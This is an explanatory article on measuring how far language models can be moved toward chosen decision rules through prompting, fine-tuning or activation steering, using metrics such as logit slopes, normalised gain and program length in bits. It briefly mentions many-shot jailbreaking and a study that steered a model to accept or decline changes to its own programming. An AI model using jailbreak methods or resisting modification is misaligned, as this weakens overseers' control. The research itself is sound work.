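# Measuring how far a language model can be moved toward a chosen decision rule by prompting, fine-tuning or activation steering

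## What does it mean to move a model toward a decision rule?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next in a document. Companies have built these models into chatbots, shopping tools and travel planners, which increasingly make choices for people. A user can change how a model chooses by writing instructions (prompting), a developer can train it further (fine-tuning), and someone with access to the network's internals can alter the numbers that pass through it while it runs (activation steering). Researchers have mostly studied these methods one at a time. It is unclear whether a single measure could capture how far a given model will move toward a given decision rule, whichever method is used.

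A *decision rule* maps the facts of a case to a choice. "Take the cheaper option" is a decision rule. So is "take the option whose name comes first in the alphabet", which is just as well defined, though hardly anyone would want it. The *target* is the rule someone tries to move the model toward, and the *baseline* is the model's behaviour before anyone intervenes.

### Two apartments and a weighted sum

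Suppose a model has to choose between two apartments, A and B, and knows the monthly rent, size and commute of each. A simple rule gives each attribute a weight, adds up the weighted values and takes the apartment with the higher total. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used rules of exactly this kind, with five attributes, for choices between condos, refrigerators and 98 other sorts of thing. Dollars, square metres and minutes do not add up as they stand, so in their analysis they divide the difference between the two options on each attribute by that attribute's range:

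d = (A's value − B's value) / (largest value − smallest value)

Here is an invented case, with two possible rules.

| Attribute | Apartment A | Apartment B | Range | d | Ordinary weight | Odd weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | $1,500 | $2,000 | $1,000 to $3,000 | −0.25 | −4 | −1 |
| Size | 50 m² | 70 m² | 30 to 110 m² | −0.25 | +2 | −4 |
| Commute | 40 min | 20 min | 10 to 60 min | +0.40 | −3 | +2 |

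With the ordinary weights, the weighted differences sum to 1.0 − 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7. The total is negative, so B wins. Its larger size and shorter distance to work outweigh its higher price. The odd weights describe someone who wants a small apartment far from the office. With them, the sum is 0.25 + 1.0 + 0.8 = 2.05, so A wins.

A language model produces probabilities, so it is more useful to let the weighted difference set the *chance* of choosing A. The usual way is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability:

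P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃

The β's for the three attributes are the weights, and β₀ measures any pull toward the option labeled "A", regardless of what it contains. With β₀ at zero, the ordinary rule gives A a probability of 0.33 and the odd rule gives it 0.89. Doubling all the ordinary weights lowers the probability of A to 0.20. The trade-off between rent and size stays the same because the ratios between the weights haven't changed, but the larger overall scale means the chooser applies that trade-off more consistently.

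### Recovering the weights from choices

Researchers estimate how much weight a language model gives each attribute by fitting a logistic regression to its choices, because the model's own report of its weights may be wrong. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), the attribute a model named as most important was the one that best explained its choices only 61% of the time.

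They show the model many pairs, record which letter it picks each time, and look for the β's that make the recorded choices most probable. A single choice says little. If the model follows a weighted sum without error, then choosing B over A in the table above tells us only that its weights lie on one side of a plane in the space of possible weights. The next pair, with different differences, cuts that space again along another plane. After enough varied pairs what remains is a narrow cone, which fixes the ratios between the weights but not their scale. (For a perfectly consistent chooser, larger β's always fit a little better, without limit. Plunkett and colleagues avoid this by starting from a standard normal prior on each weight, which keeps the estimates finite.)

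The ratio of two weights can be read as an exchange rate. The ordinary rule assigns a weight of −4 to a rent range of $2,000, or −0.002 per dollar, and +2 to a size range of 80 m², or 0.025 per square metre. A chooser with those weights would pay $12.50 more a month for one more square metre. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, calculated such prices for hotel rooms from 240 pairwise choices per condition. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) applies the same ratio to ways of running a hospital emergency department.

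Freedman and Toni fitted a regression with four attributes to the choices of eight model configurations, and the fitted rule matched the models' own choices on new problems 80.4% of the time. When they replaced one attribute with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, it came out as the decisive attribute in under 2% of cases. This is decent evidence that the fitted weights reflect something real about how the models choose. The rule still leaves about a fifth of the choices unexplained, presumably in part because a model sometimes answers the same question differently when it sees it twice.

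The method can fail. Reusens and colleagues tried four smaller models and had to drop them because the models often took the first option whatever it contained, the regressions explained little, and some price weights came out positive, meaning that a higher price made an option more likely to be chosen. Freedman and Toni guard against the first problem by showing every pair twice with the labels exchanged, so that β₀ captures any bias toward "A" and the attribute weights are unaffected. A positive price weight suggests a problem in a study of sensible hotel bookings, but it is the correct result if a model has been moved toward a rule that favours high rent and has learned to follow it. Researchers can tell a strange rule from noise by checking how well the fitted rule predicts new choices, whatever the signs of its weights.

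### How each technique works on the apartments

Prompting changes only the model's input text. In the simplest form, the user tells the model to score each apartment with given weights and answer with the letter of the one that scores higher. The model then has to interpret the rule and calculate the scores. The user can instead leave the rule unstated and show past choices, such as "between these two, the answer was B", before giving the new pair. Researchers call this *in-context learning* and the examples *shots*; the model has to infer the rule from them. Reusens and colleagues found that even a few shots move the fitted weights. Examples in which the expensive room was chosen raised the prices for amenities implied by the model's choices, and examples in which the cheap room was chosen lowered them. The effect lasts as long as the text stays in the prompt.

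Fine-tuning can train the model on the same kind of examples. The developer generates pairs of apartments, labels each pair with the letter the target rule would choose, and trains the network to give those letters a high probability. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that engineers also call weights, which are different from the attribute weights in a decision rule. LoRA, a popular variant that takes less computation, freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices for each of 100 fictional decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. The attribute weights never appeared in the training text. The researchers then collected 50 new choices per character and ran the regression. The recovered weights correlated with the targets at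 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The models had therefore learned something close to each rule, though the prompt still had to say whose choice it was.

Activation steering leaves both the prompt and the parameters alone. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, the *activations*, and passes it on to the next layer. To steer, a researcher needs contrasting cases: for the apartments, the same pair once followed by the answer the target rule gives and once by the other answer. The researcher records the activations h at one layer for both versions, subtracts, and averages over N such contrasts:

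v = (1/N) Σ [h(answer fits the target) − h(answer does not)]

When the model is later given a new pair, the researcher adds this *steering vector* to its activations at that layer, h ← h + αv, where α is the steering strength. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) attributes averaging over many contrasts to a method called Contrastive Activation Addition; an earlier method, Activation Addition, used a single pair of prompts.

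If the target's answer is "A" in every contrast, the difference will largely represent the letter A, and adding it will make the model answer "A" more often without changing how it weighs rent. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) describes the standard precaution, which is to randomise which letter goes with which answer. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, demonstrated the problem on a dataset of social norms where the possible answers were "taboo", "normal" and "expected". They built vectors with one fixed lettering of these answers. Under that lettering, steering raised the margin of the intended judgement over its rival by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale. When they rotated the letters by one place and kept the same vectors, steering changed the margin for the intended judgement by −0.33 but still raised the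 margin for the *old letter* by 3.00. On another dataset of social judgements, the vectors did follow the meaning of the answers, but anyone steering a model toward an apartment rule would still need to rule out this problem.

Steering toward a rule like the apartment one is also difficult because the right answer is A in some cases and B in others. A fixed vector added just before the output shifts the odds of "A" by roughly the same amount every time, which changes only β₀ in the logistic formula. To change the trade-off between rent and size, the vector has to enter early enough for later layers to combine it with the facts of the case.

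The techniques also require different kinds of access. Anyone who can type to a model can prompt it. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's parameters or to a training service run by the developer, which Plunkett and colleagues used. Steering requires reading and overwriting activations while the model runs, which in practice usually means using a model with public parameters or working at the company that made it. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) studied prompting partly because it requires less access, although they consider the other two techniques generally more effective.

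### Following a rule and being movable toward it

Whether a model follows a rule now and whether someone could make it follow the rule are separate questions. The first concerns *alignment* with that rule. The second concerns *alignability*: how close a model's choices can be brought to a target within a stated budget, such as a number of examples or an amount of computation. In symbols, for a model M, a target r and a budget b,

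alignability(M, r, b) = the largest agreement with r that M shows under any intervention costing at most b

One simple measure of agreement is the share of cases in which the model and the rule choose the same apartment. The definition doesn't require the target rule to be good. A model that chooses cheap, large, central apartments at baseline is already aligned with the ordinary rule, but that doesn't show whether anyone could move it toward the odd one.

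The distinction is well established, but the second property has several names. Miehling and colleagues call it *steerability*, and criticise much of the field for treating steering and aligning as the same thing. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction for medical triage, and *From Talk to Triage* uses "alignability" for alignment that varies with the domain, task and user. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses *adaptability* to avoid confusion with "alignment" in the AI safety sense, and defines it with an explicit budget in bits. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses *controllability*, a term from control theory. This is a stricter requirement than the others because the user must be able to reach the desired outputs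 from every starting point.

*What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a model can produce at all from what a person with a particular goal can get it to produce. In the apartment example, any model can print "A" or "B", so the only difficulty is getting it to print the right letter in each case.

### Why the technique gets in the way

Most published scores come from one technique, which covers only some of the interventions the definition permits. The best result therefore cannot exceed the true maximum and may fall below it. In practice, researchers do not find even the best intervention of that one kind. They find whatever their procedure for writing prompts or building vectors produces.

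In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) tried to make Gemma-2-9B-Instruct more or less willing to take risky gambles. A vector built by contrasting words for risk with words for safety had little effect. Vectors built by relating the model's own stated or revealed valuations of gambles to its activations worked well on the same model and test gambles. Someone who had tried only the first vector might have wrongly concluded that the model's attitude to risk was hard to steer.

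A measure that does not depend on the technique would therefore be useful, because it would let someone compare two models without wondering whether one of them merely suited the prompt. Some researchers already write as if such a measure made sense. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) defines adaptation by its effect on behaviour and treats the mechanism as secondary. Cheng and colleagues intend their framework for any means of control, though they mostly test it on prompts. Miehling and colleagues are less hopeful, writing that the analysis "inherently depends on the method used". Both positions could be partly right, since a model may be generally easy or hard to move with any technique and still respond unusually to one of them.

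### What "arbitrary" asks for

The definition above applies to one target at a time. Measuring a model's alignability in general requires testing many targets, and the choice of targets can determine the result. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) notes that benchmarks drawn from real conversations lean toward common requests. People often ask for a text to be more formal and longer, but seldom for it to be more formal and shorter. The paper proposes sampling goals uniformly, so that rare combinations count as much as common ones. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) likewise proposes benchmarks that reward models for steering to arbitrary trade-offs.

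Plunkett and colleagues did the equivalent for decision rules by drawing every attribute weight at random between −100 and +100. Their characters were as likely to want small condos with low ceilings as large ones with high ceilings. With three attributes, this gives the conventional signs (low rent, large size, short commute) only one time in eight. Each set of weights is also exactly as likely as the set with every sign reversed, which gives the opposite choice in every case. A model that ignores the target will therefore agree with it half the time on average, whatever the model's default choices, and agreement reliably above half is due to the intervention.

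Choosing weights at random still covers only some of the rules that "arbitrary" could include. Many sensible rules are not weighted sums, such as "take the cheaper apartment unless its commute is over 45 minutes". Even for twenty pairs of apartments, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible ways to assign the answers, and most follow no pattern that anyone could put into words. A claim about arbitrary targets therefore needs to specify the family of rules the targets come from.

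## How is movement toward a target measured?

Suppose a model agrees with the odd apartment rule on 60 of 100 test pairs before an intervention and on 85 afterwards. The final score of 85 doesn't measure how far the model moved, because another model might have agreed on 84 from the start. The increase of 25 is also hard to compare across models, since the second model could have improved by at most 16. Any measure of movement has to account for the baseline. It also needs a unit, and researchers have used different ones: yes-or-no answers to questions about personality, the raw scores a network gives to answer letters, and distances between texts.

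### Personality traits and the room left to move

Miehling and colleagues describe a model's behaviour by its *evaluation profile*, the joint probability distribution of its scores on a set of traits. Their traits come from a collection of statements published by the AI company Anthropic. For agreeableness, one statement is about treating people with kindness and another about enjoying arguments. To push a model toward a trait, they put k of these statements into the system prompt (text that comes before the user's message) as principles the model abides by. They then show it other statements about the same trait and ask whether each is something it would say. Some of these express the trait and some its opposite, so that a model that tends to answer "yes" isn't mistaken for one that has the trait. Each statement is labelled for only one trait, so in practice the joint distribution reduces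 to a separate distribution for each trait, and the benchmark can't detect whether a push on one trait also moved another.

For each trait they compare the model's profile with two extreme ones, in which every answer goes in the positive direction (p̂⁺) or in the negative direction (p̂⁻). The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, W. If the distributions were piles of sand, this would be the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, counting both how much sand moves and how far. The index for the positive direction is

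γ⁺(k) = [W(p, p̂⁺) − W(pₖ⁺, p̂⁺)] / W(p̂⁻, p̂⁺)

where p is the baseline profile and pₖ⁺ is the profile after k positive statements. The first term, which they call the *steering capacity*, is the room the model has left in that direction. The index for the negative direction has the same form. Both run from −1 to 1, and a value below zero means that the model moved the wrong way.

For narrow profiles, W is roughly the distance between their centres. On a scale from 0 to 1 with the target at 1, a model that moves from 0.60 to 0.85 gets an index of about (0.40 − 0.15) / 1 = 0.25. The denominator is the length of the whole scale, so this model's index could not have exceeded about 0.40. A low index can mean that the model responded weakly to the prompt or that it started close to the target.

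Miehling and colleagues tested six open models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft on 32 traits. A single statement moved Llama 3 8B by an average of 0.22 on the index in the positive direction and 0.56 in the negative direction. For IBM's Granite 7B, the figures were 0.05 and 0.16. Models generally moved further in the negative direction, but some of that difference may reflect where they started, because a model whose baseline leans positive has more room to move down. Baselines were often skewed. For example, nearly all of Phi-3-mini's answers on openness were at one end. Miehling and colleagues attribute the limited movement they found to both skewed baselines and a real resistance to steering, but the index does not separate the two.

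Plotting the index against k gives a *steerability curve*. The more advanced models had curves that rose higher and flattened after fewer statements, probably because they had already inferred the requested behaviour. Adding statements sometimes reduced the effect, particularly with Phi-3-medium. One suggested explanation is a defence against many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the prompt with examples of unwanted behaviour. Because the curve can fall, using the whole budget doesn't always give the best result. Alignability is defined as the best result within the budget, so an evaluator needs the highest point on the curve up to that budget.

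### The slope of a preference

Studies of activation steering often use a finer unit, the difference between the logits of two answers. A *logit* is the raw score a language model gives each candidate for its next token (a word or part of a word). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The difference between two logits is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If the logit of "A" is 1 higher than that of "B", the model is about 2.7 times as likely to answer "A" as "B".

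Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used this difference to measure a model's preference for the target's answer:

m = logit(target's answer) − logit(other answer)

When nearly all the probability is on the two letters, m does the same job as z in the apartment formula, except that an evaluator can read it directly from the network on each pair instead of estimating it from many choices. Tan and colleagues averaged m over the test cases at seven steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, and fitted a straight line by least squares. Their steerability score is the slope of that line:

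S = Σ (αₖ − ᾱ)(m̄ₖ − m̄) / Σ (αₖ − ᾱ)²

Here m̄ₖ is the average preference at strength αₖ, and ᾱ and m̄ are the averages of αₖ and m̄ₖ over the seven strengths. A slope of 2 means each extra unit of strength adds about 2 to the average logit difference. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

The measure uses logits rather than probabilities because a probability near 0 or 1 changes little even when the logits change a lot. Raising the logit difference m from 0 to 1 takes the probability from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 4 to 5 takes it only from 98.2% to 99.3%. The logit difference should respond more linearly to a change in activations, which makes a fitted line more reasonable. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) still uses the measure, applying it to six models and 38 datasets.

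The slope, however, depends on what counts as a strength of 1. Doubling the length of a steering vector doubles the slope without changing the model. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built vectors in two ways, by averaging differences between activations and by training a linear classifier (a *probe*) to tell the two kinds of activation apart. On two of their three models, the probe vectors needed strengths about 20 times larger to have a comparable effect. On the third model, the useful range for probe vectors was more than 20 times smaller than on the other two. A slope can rank targets for one model and one method of building vectors, but comparing raw slopes between models or methods is risky.

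The relationship between steering strength and movement toward the target is also nonlinear. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved for a simplified model that the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as strength increases, and they found mostly the same shape in real language models. They also proved that in a standard transformer, at very large strengths, the steering vector outweighs everything else and the logits approach values that no longer depend on the prompt. That is a serious problem for a decision rule, whose answer depends on the case. Fan and colleagues similarly found that the success rate in generated text rose with strength and then fell as the outputs stopped answering the prompt coherently. The fitted slope therefore depends on whether the chosen strengths include the flat part of the curve.

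Even where the line fits well, the average can rise without any choice changing. Suppose there are ten apartment pairs, six with m = 2 and four with m = −1. If steering raises m to 5 on the six and leaves the other four unchanged, the average rises from 0.8 to 2.6. The model has become more confident on the six pairs where its most likely answer already matched the target, but it still doesn't match on the other four.

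A difference in likelihood can also mislead by moving in the intended direction while the target behaviour becomes less likely. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, measured the likelihood of text showing the target behaviour separately from that of text showing the opposite. With a vector for short-sighted preferences, the first fell by 0.02 and the second by 0.05 on their normalised scale, in the cases where the unsteered model's preference for the target was weakest. This problem hardly matters when the only possible answers are "A" and "B", because one can rise only if the other falls. It matters more when a model writes freely. Pres and colleagues also steered Llama 2 7B Chat to accept changes to its programming. It authorised a change when the prompt listed the two answers, but declined when the same question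 came without them.

### Distance to a goal with several attributes

The persona index and the slope each measure only one quantity, so neither would show that a text made harder to read, as requested, had also become more formal. To capture such changes, Chang and colleagues represent each text as a point in a space with four dimensions: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They calculate each with a fixed formula, such as one based on word and sentence length, so that a judge model's mistakes don't affect the scores. They rescale each dimension so that 0 and 1 mark the ends of the middle 95% of their 8,303 texts.

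A request to rewrite a text then involves three points: the source z₀, the goal z\* and the model's output ẑ. With ‖ ‖ for straight-line distance, the measures are

steering error = ‖ẑ − z\*‖

miscalibration = (size of the error along the requested direction) / ‖z\* − z₀‖

orthogonality = (size of the error at right angles to it) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot as a share of the requested change. Orthogonality is the unrequested movement as a share of all movement. Suppose a text scores 0.40 for both reading difficulty and formality, and the user wants difficulty at 0.70 with formality unchanged. The model's rewrite scores 0.60 for difficulty and 0.55 for formality. The steering error, which is the distance from the rewrite to the target, is √(0.10² + 0.15²) = 0.18. Miscalibration is 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33. The total movement is √(0.20² + 0.15²) = 0.25, so orthogonality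 is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.60.

For the main test, Chang and colleagues drew 64 source texts spread evenly over the four dimensions and gave each text 32 goals, for a total of 2,048 requests. Each goal was a change of between 0.1 and 0.7 in each of three randomly chosen dimensions, with no change in the fourth. They used a template to put the goals into words, with "slightly" for changes under 0.2 and "much" for those over 0.5. Before computing the errors, they sorted goals and outputs into the same coarse levels so that vague wording wouldn't count against the model.

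Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest of the Llama models, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random. GPT-4.1 had the lowest error of any model with a single attempt, at 0.429. Larger models were better at making changes of the right size, and miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects hardly improved. The lowest median orthogonality was 0.718, again for Llama-3.3-70B, so the unrequested part of a typical rewrite's movement was about as large as the requested part. Requests that went against the usual pattern were harder, with a median error of 0.535 when difficulty and formality had to move in opposite directions and 0.404 when they had to move together. None of these models is newer than 2025, so the error levels are out of date, and the comparison between ways of steering one model is more useful.

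Prompt engineering did little for that model, Llama-3.1-8B. Chang and colleagues tried adding specific editing advice, asking the model to plan its edits first, and telling it to change nothing else. The best combination reduced miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but orthogonality stayed high under every prompt. *Best-of-N sampling*, where the model writes N versions and the evaluator keeps the one with the lowest error, worked better. With N = 4, the small model's median error was 0.404, lower than every larger model's error on a single attempt. So the model could already produce good rewrites but rarely did. Each further doubling of N reduced the median error by at most 0.031.

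They then fine-tuned the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. They rewarded low steering error. To keep the problem simple, they used only difficulty and formality and requested one change at a time. They tested the fine-tuned model on 64 texts not seen in training. The figures here are means.

| Llama-3.1-8B, two attributes | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
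|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one attempt | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

After training, a single attempt came closer to the goal than the best of 128 attempts had before training. Nearly all of the improvement was in miscalibration, and side effects remained. The untrained model's low orthogonality slightly overstates how well it avoided side effects, because it copied the source text on 135 of the 1,024 requests, and a copy contains no unrequested changes. The last row shows the risk of using only one of the components. A model rewarded only for avoiding side effects avoided them but ended up further from its goals than the untrained model.

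Chang and colleagues also report that training made the two attributes easier to control independently. Before training, orthogonality (where higher values mean more side effects) was 0.330 for requests to move the attributes in opposite directions and 0.216 for requests to move them together. Afterwards, the figures were 0.317 and 0.322. The gap shrank from 0.114 to 0.005 mainly because side effects got worse on the easier requests, which were those to move both attributes together.

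Of the three measures, this one depends least on the technique, because it is based only on the output's position. Chang and colleagues used the same distance for prompting, repeated sampling and fine-tuning. They did not try activation steering, although the formulas allow it. Fine-tuning had an advantage because its reward was the evaluation measure itself, and it used 64 attempts at each of 3,072 training requests.

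### The share of the distance covered

A steering error of 0.18 means little unless we know how far away the goal was. An obvious remedy is to divide the reduction in distance by the initial distance, which gives the *normalised gain*:

g = (D₀ − D₁) / D₀

D₀ is the distance between the model's behaviour and the target at baseline, and D₁ is the distance after the intervention. A gain of 1 means the model reached the target, 0 means it got no closer, and a negative value means it moved away. In the rewriting example, the distance to the target fell from 0.30 to 0.18, so the gain is 0.40.

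In the apartment example, the simplest measure of distance is the number of test pairs on which the model's choice differs from the rule's. The following numbers are invented.

| Intervention | Agreement before | Agreement after | D₀ | D₁ | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 60 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 40 | 15 | 0.625 |
| Activation steering | 60 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 40 | 25 | 0.375 |
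| Fine-tuning | 60 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 40 | 5 | 0.875 |

Normalised gain is a natural candidate for comparing techniques because its calculation doesn't involve prompts, parameters or vectors. On a 100-point scale, moving from 90 to 100 gives a normalised gain of 1, whereas an index that divides by the whole scale would give 0.1.

This ratio is well known in physics teaching, where Richard Hake popularised it in 1998 to compare courses whose students started with different test scores. It has been controversial there. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) studied 4,551 students in 89 courses and concluded that the ratio favours groups with high initial scores. They preferred Cohen's d, which divides the improvement by the standard deviation of the scores. Earlier authors disagreed about the bias. Hake found no correlation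 between the ratio and the starting score, while others found a positive one, and one pair argued that the version calculated for individual students favours those with low initial scores.

The same doubt applies to language models. Going from 60 to 80 and going from 90 to 95 both halve the distance to 100, but they may not be equally hard. The last few disagreements might be between nearly equal apartments, where a model that has learned slightly wrong weights will keep choosing wrongly. A study that reports normalised gains should therefore also report the baselines, so that readers can check whether the gains just depend on the baselines.

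### When a slope and an endpoint disagree

Normalised gain depends only on where the model starts and ends, while the slope describes how quickly it responds along the way. The two can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose two models respond linearly to steering, and both become incoherent at strengths above 2.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference at baseline | −6 | −1 |
| Logit difference at strength 2 | −2 | +1 |
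| Slope | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of the target's answer | 0.2%, then 12% | 27%, then 73% |
| Normalised gain in that chance | 0.12 | 0.63 |

Model P is twice as responsive as Model Q, but it starts so far from the rule that it still usually gives the wrong answer at the highest usable strength. Model Q ends up following the rule most of the time. P would also reach +1 if it stayed coherent up to a strength of 3.5. The slope measures how sensitive a model is to a particular vector, but the endpoint is the right measure of alignability.

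### Targets close to the baseline

Normalised gain is unreliable when the model already follows the target. If baseline agreement is 98 out of 100, D₀ is 2. Repeating the test without any intervention would then give a gain of −0.5 if chance added one disagreement, or +0.5 if it removed one. At a baseline of 60, one changed choice shifts the gain by 0.025. If baseline agreement is perfect, D₀ is zero and the gain is undefined.

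A target that the model already nearly matches can distort the average gain, where gain is the fraction of the initial disagreement that an intervention removes. Suppose an intervention raises agreement with one rule from 60% to 85% and lowers agreement with another from 98% to 95%. The gains are 0.625 and −1.5, and their mean of −0.44 makes the intervention look harmful. Adding up the disagreement across both rules before calculating the gain gives a more sensible result. Total disagreement falls from 42 to 20 percentage points, so the pooled gain is 1 − 20/42 = 0.52. The drawback is that pooling gives more weight to rules the model initially disagreed with more.

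Another option is to set such cases aside. Fan and colleagues drop every combination of prompt and concept where the unsteered model already shows the concept. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) puts them in a separate category, using a judge model that scores each trait from 0 to 100. A trait counts as *natural* if the baseline is at least 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points, and as *steerable* if the baseline is below 70 and steering adds at least 10. Setting these cases aside avoids the misleading ratio, but it removes different targets for models with different baselines. The models' averages then cover different sets of rules, unless the evaluator keeps only the rules that are far from both baselines.

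A partial remedy for apartment rules is to test each set of weights together with its opposite. The model will then disagree with at least one rule in each pair on at least half the cases. For example, a model that agrees with a rule 98% of the time agrees with the reversed rule only 2% of the time.

### What a measure has to fix

Even with a good formula, the result depends on choices the evaluator makes in advance, probably most of all on the choice of targets. Chang and colleagues sample goals uniformly. Vafa and colleagues take an output the model has already produced and ask people to reproduce it by prompting. A disappointing result can mean that the model can't make anything better (the *producibility gap*) or that the user can't get it to (the *steerability gap*). Since the model has already produced the goal, the producibility gap is zero and any failure is due to steering. In their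 study of ten image generators, raters would have been dissatisfied with 60% of the attempts. The method isolates the user's difficulty well, but it would be unsuitable for arbitrary decision rules because it leaves out any rule the model never follows. Vafa and colleagues point out that even a model that could produce only one output would be perfectly steerable by this measure.

An evaluator can measure distance from the target simply by counting how often the model disagrees with the target rule, but the count depends on the test pairs. If one apartment in most pairs is cheaper, larger and closer to work, the ordinary rule and many similar rules will all pick it, so a model that follows the wrong one will still match the target almost every time. The evaluator could instead compare the fitted attribute weights with the target weights, using Chang and colleagues' formulas to separate the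 requested change from side effects. The evaluator would first need to rescale the weights to the same overall size, so that more consistent choices aren't mistaken for a change in trade-offs.

How far a model moves depends on the size of the intervention, so a single figure for movement needs a stated budget. Without one, a reported gain could reflect one sentence of instructions or a week of training. Miehling and colleagues count statements in the prompt, Tan and colleagues vary the steering strength, and in best-of-N sampling the budget is the number of samples, N. These measures don't convert easily into one another, though one proposal for a common unit is a limit in bits.

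The test cases should be new to the model. Testing a model on the same 50 pairs of apartments used to fine-tune it may measure memory. For this reason, Miehling and colleagues keep their steering statements separate from their test statements, and Tan and colleagues build vectors on 40% of each dataset and test them on another 50%. New cases in the same format can still miss failures in other formats, as with the model that accepted changes only in multiple-choice questions. If people will use the model to write recommendations, some of the test cases should ask for written recommendations.

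Finally, the evaluator must choose whether to report an average or the worst case. An average gain of 0.5 could mean that the model half learned every rule, or that it learned half the rules perfectly and the rest not at all. Within a single target, an average can also hide inputs that move away from the target, which made up almost half of the inputs in some of Tan and colleagues' datasets. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) therefore reports the share of such inputs alongside the slope. *ORBIT* (2026), which steers several traits at once, reports the gain of the trait that improved least, because one trait can raise the mean at the expense of the others. A worst case is harder to establish than an average, because the lowest gain among 100 randomly drawn apartment rules is only the lowest in that sample, and a rule outside the sample may be harder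 to learn.

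## How can a prompt, a training run and a steering vector be put on one scale of effort?

To compare techniques fairly, an evaluator has to give each the same budget, which requires a common unit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat each intervention as a computer program that can call the model, and they measure the program's length in bits, without counting the model itself.

### The shortest program that does the job

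In their definition, a task consists of a set of possible inputs, a probability for each, and a rule for scoring the answers. A program takes an input and returns an answer, and it may run the model, whose parameters are θ, along the way. The *task complexity* is then

C(T, δ | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on task T

A model is *(b, δ)-adaptable* to a task if this length is at most b. For example, a model is (1,000, 0.9)-adaptable to the odd apartment rule if some program of 1,000 bits or fewer makes it agree with the rule on 90% of pairs.

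Alignability and task complexity describe the same curve of performance against length. Alignability is the best agreement reachable within a given budget, and task complexity is the smallest budget that reaches a given level of agreement.

The measure is based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, and no general procedure can compute either one. Finding a program that works only gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest. The length also depends on the programming language, though switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, whatever the task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use Python. They count the script and any data or parameters it loads, but not the model or the standard software libraries. They also don't count the work of finding the program, so a prompt that took a month to discover counts the same as one typed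 in a minute.

### How prompts and training runs become programs

For a prompt, the program is a short script that puts the prompt before each new input and returns the model's answer. The script stores the prompt in compressed form, using *arithmetic coding* based on the model's predictions. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about 10.

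Predictable text therefore takes fewer bits, so prompts for strange rules may take more. A prompt asking for a small apartment far from the office, for example, probably takes more bits than one asking for a large apartment close to it, because the model assigns it a lower probability. The same prompt can also take a different number of bits for different models. An evaluator who wants identical prompts to count equally for every model could instead assign a fixed number of bits to each token.

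There are two ways to turn a training run into a program. The program can contain the training examples, compressed in the same way, and repeat the training when somebody runs it. Or it can contain the result. For a LoRA adapter, that means storing the trained numbers at 16 bits each, with no need for the data. (A variant called Bayesian-LoRA also learns how many numbers to keep and how precisely to store them.)

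A training set can often be described in far fewer bits than the changes it makes to a model's weights. Earlier researchers had compressed the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original to about 1 bit per parameter. At that rate, the difference would take 3 billion bits for the smallest model that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested, whereas their largest training set takes only 30 million.

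### What a few thousand bits buy

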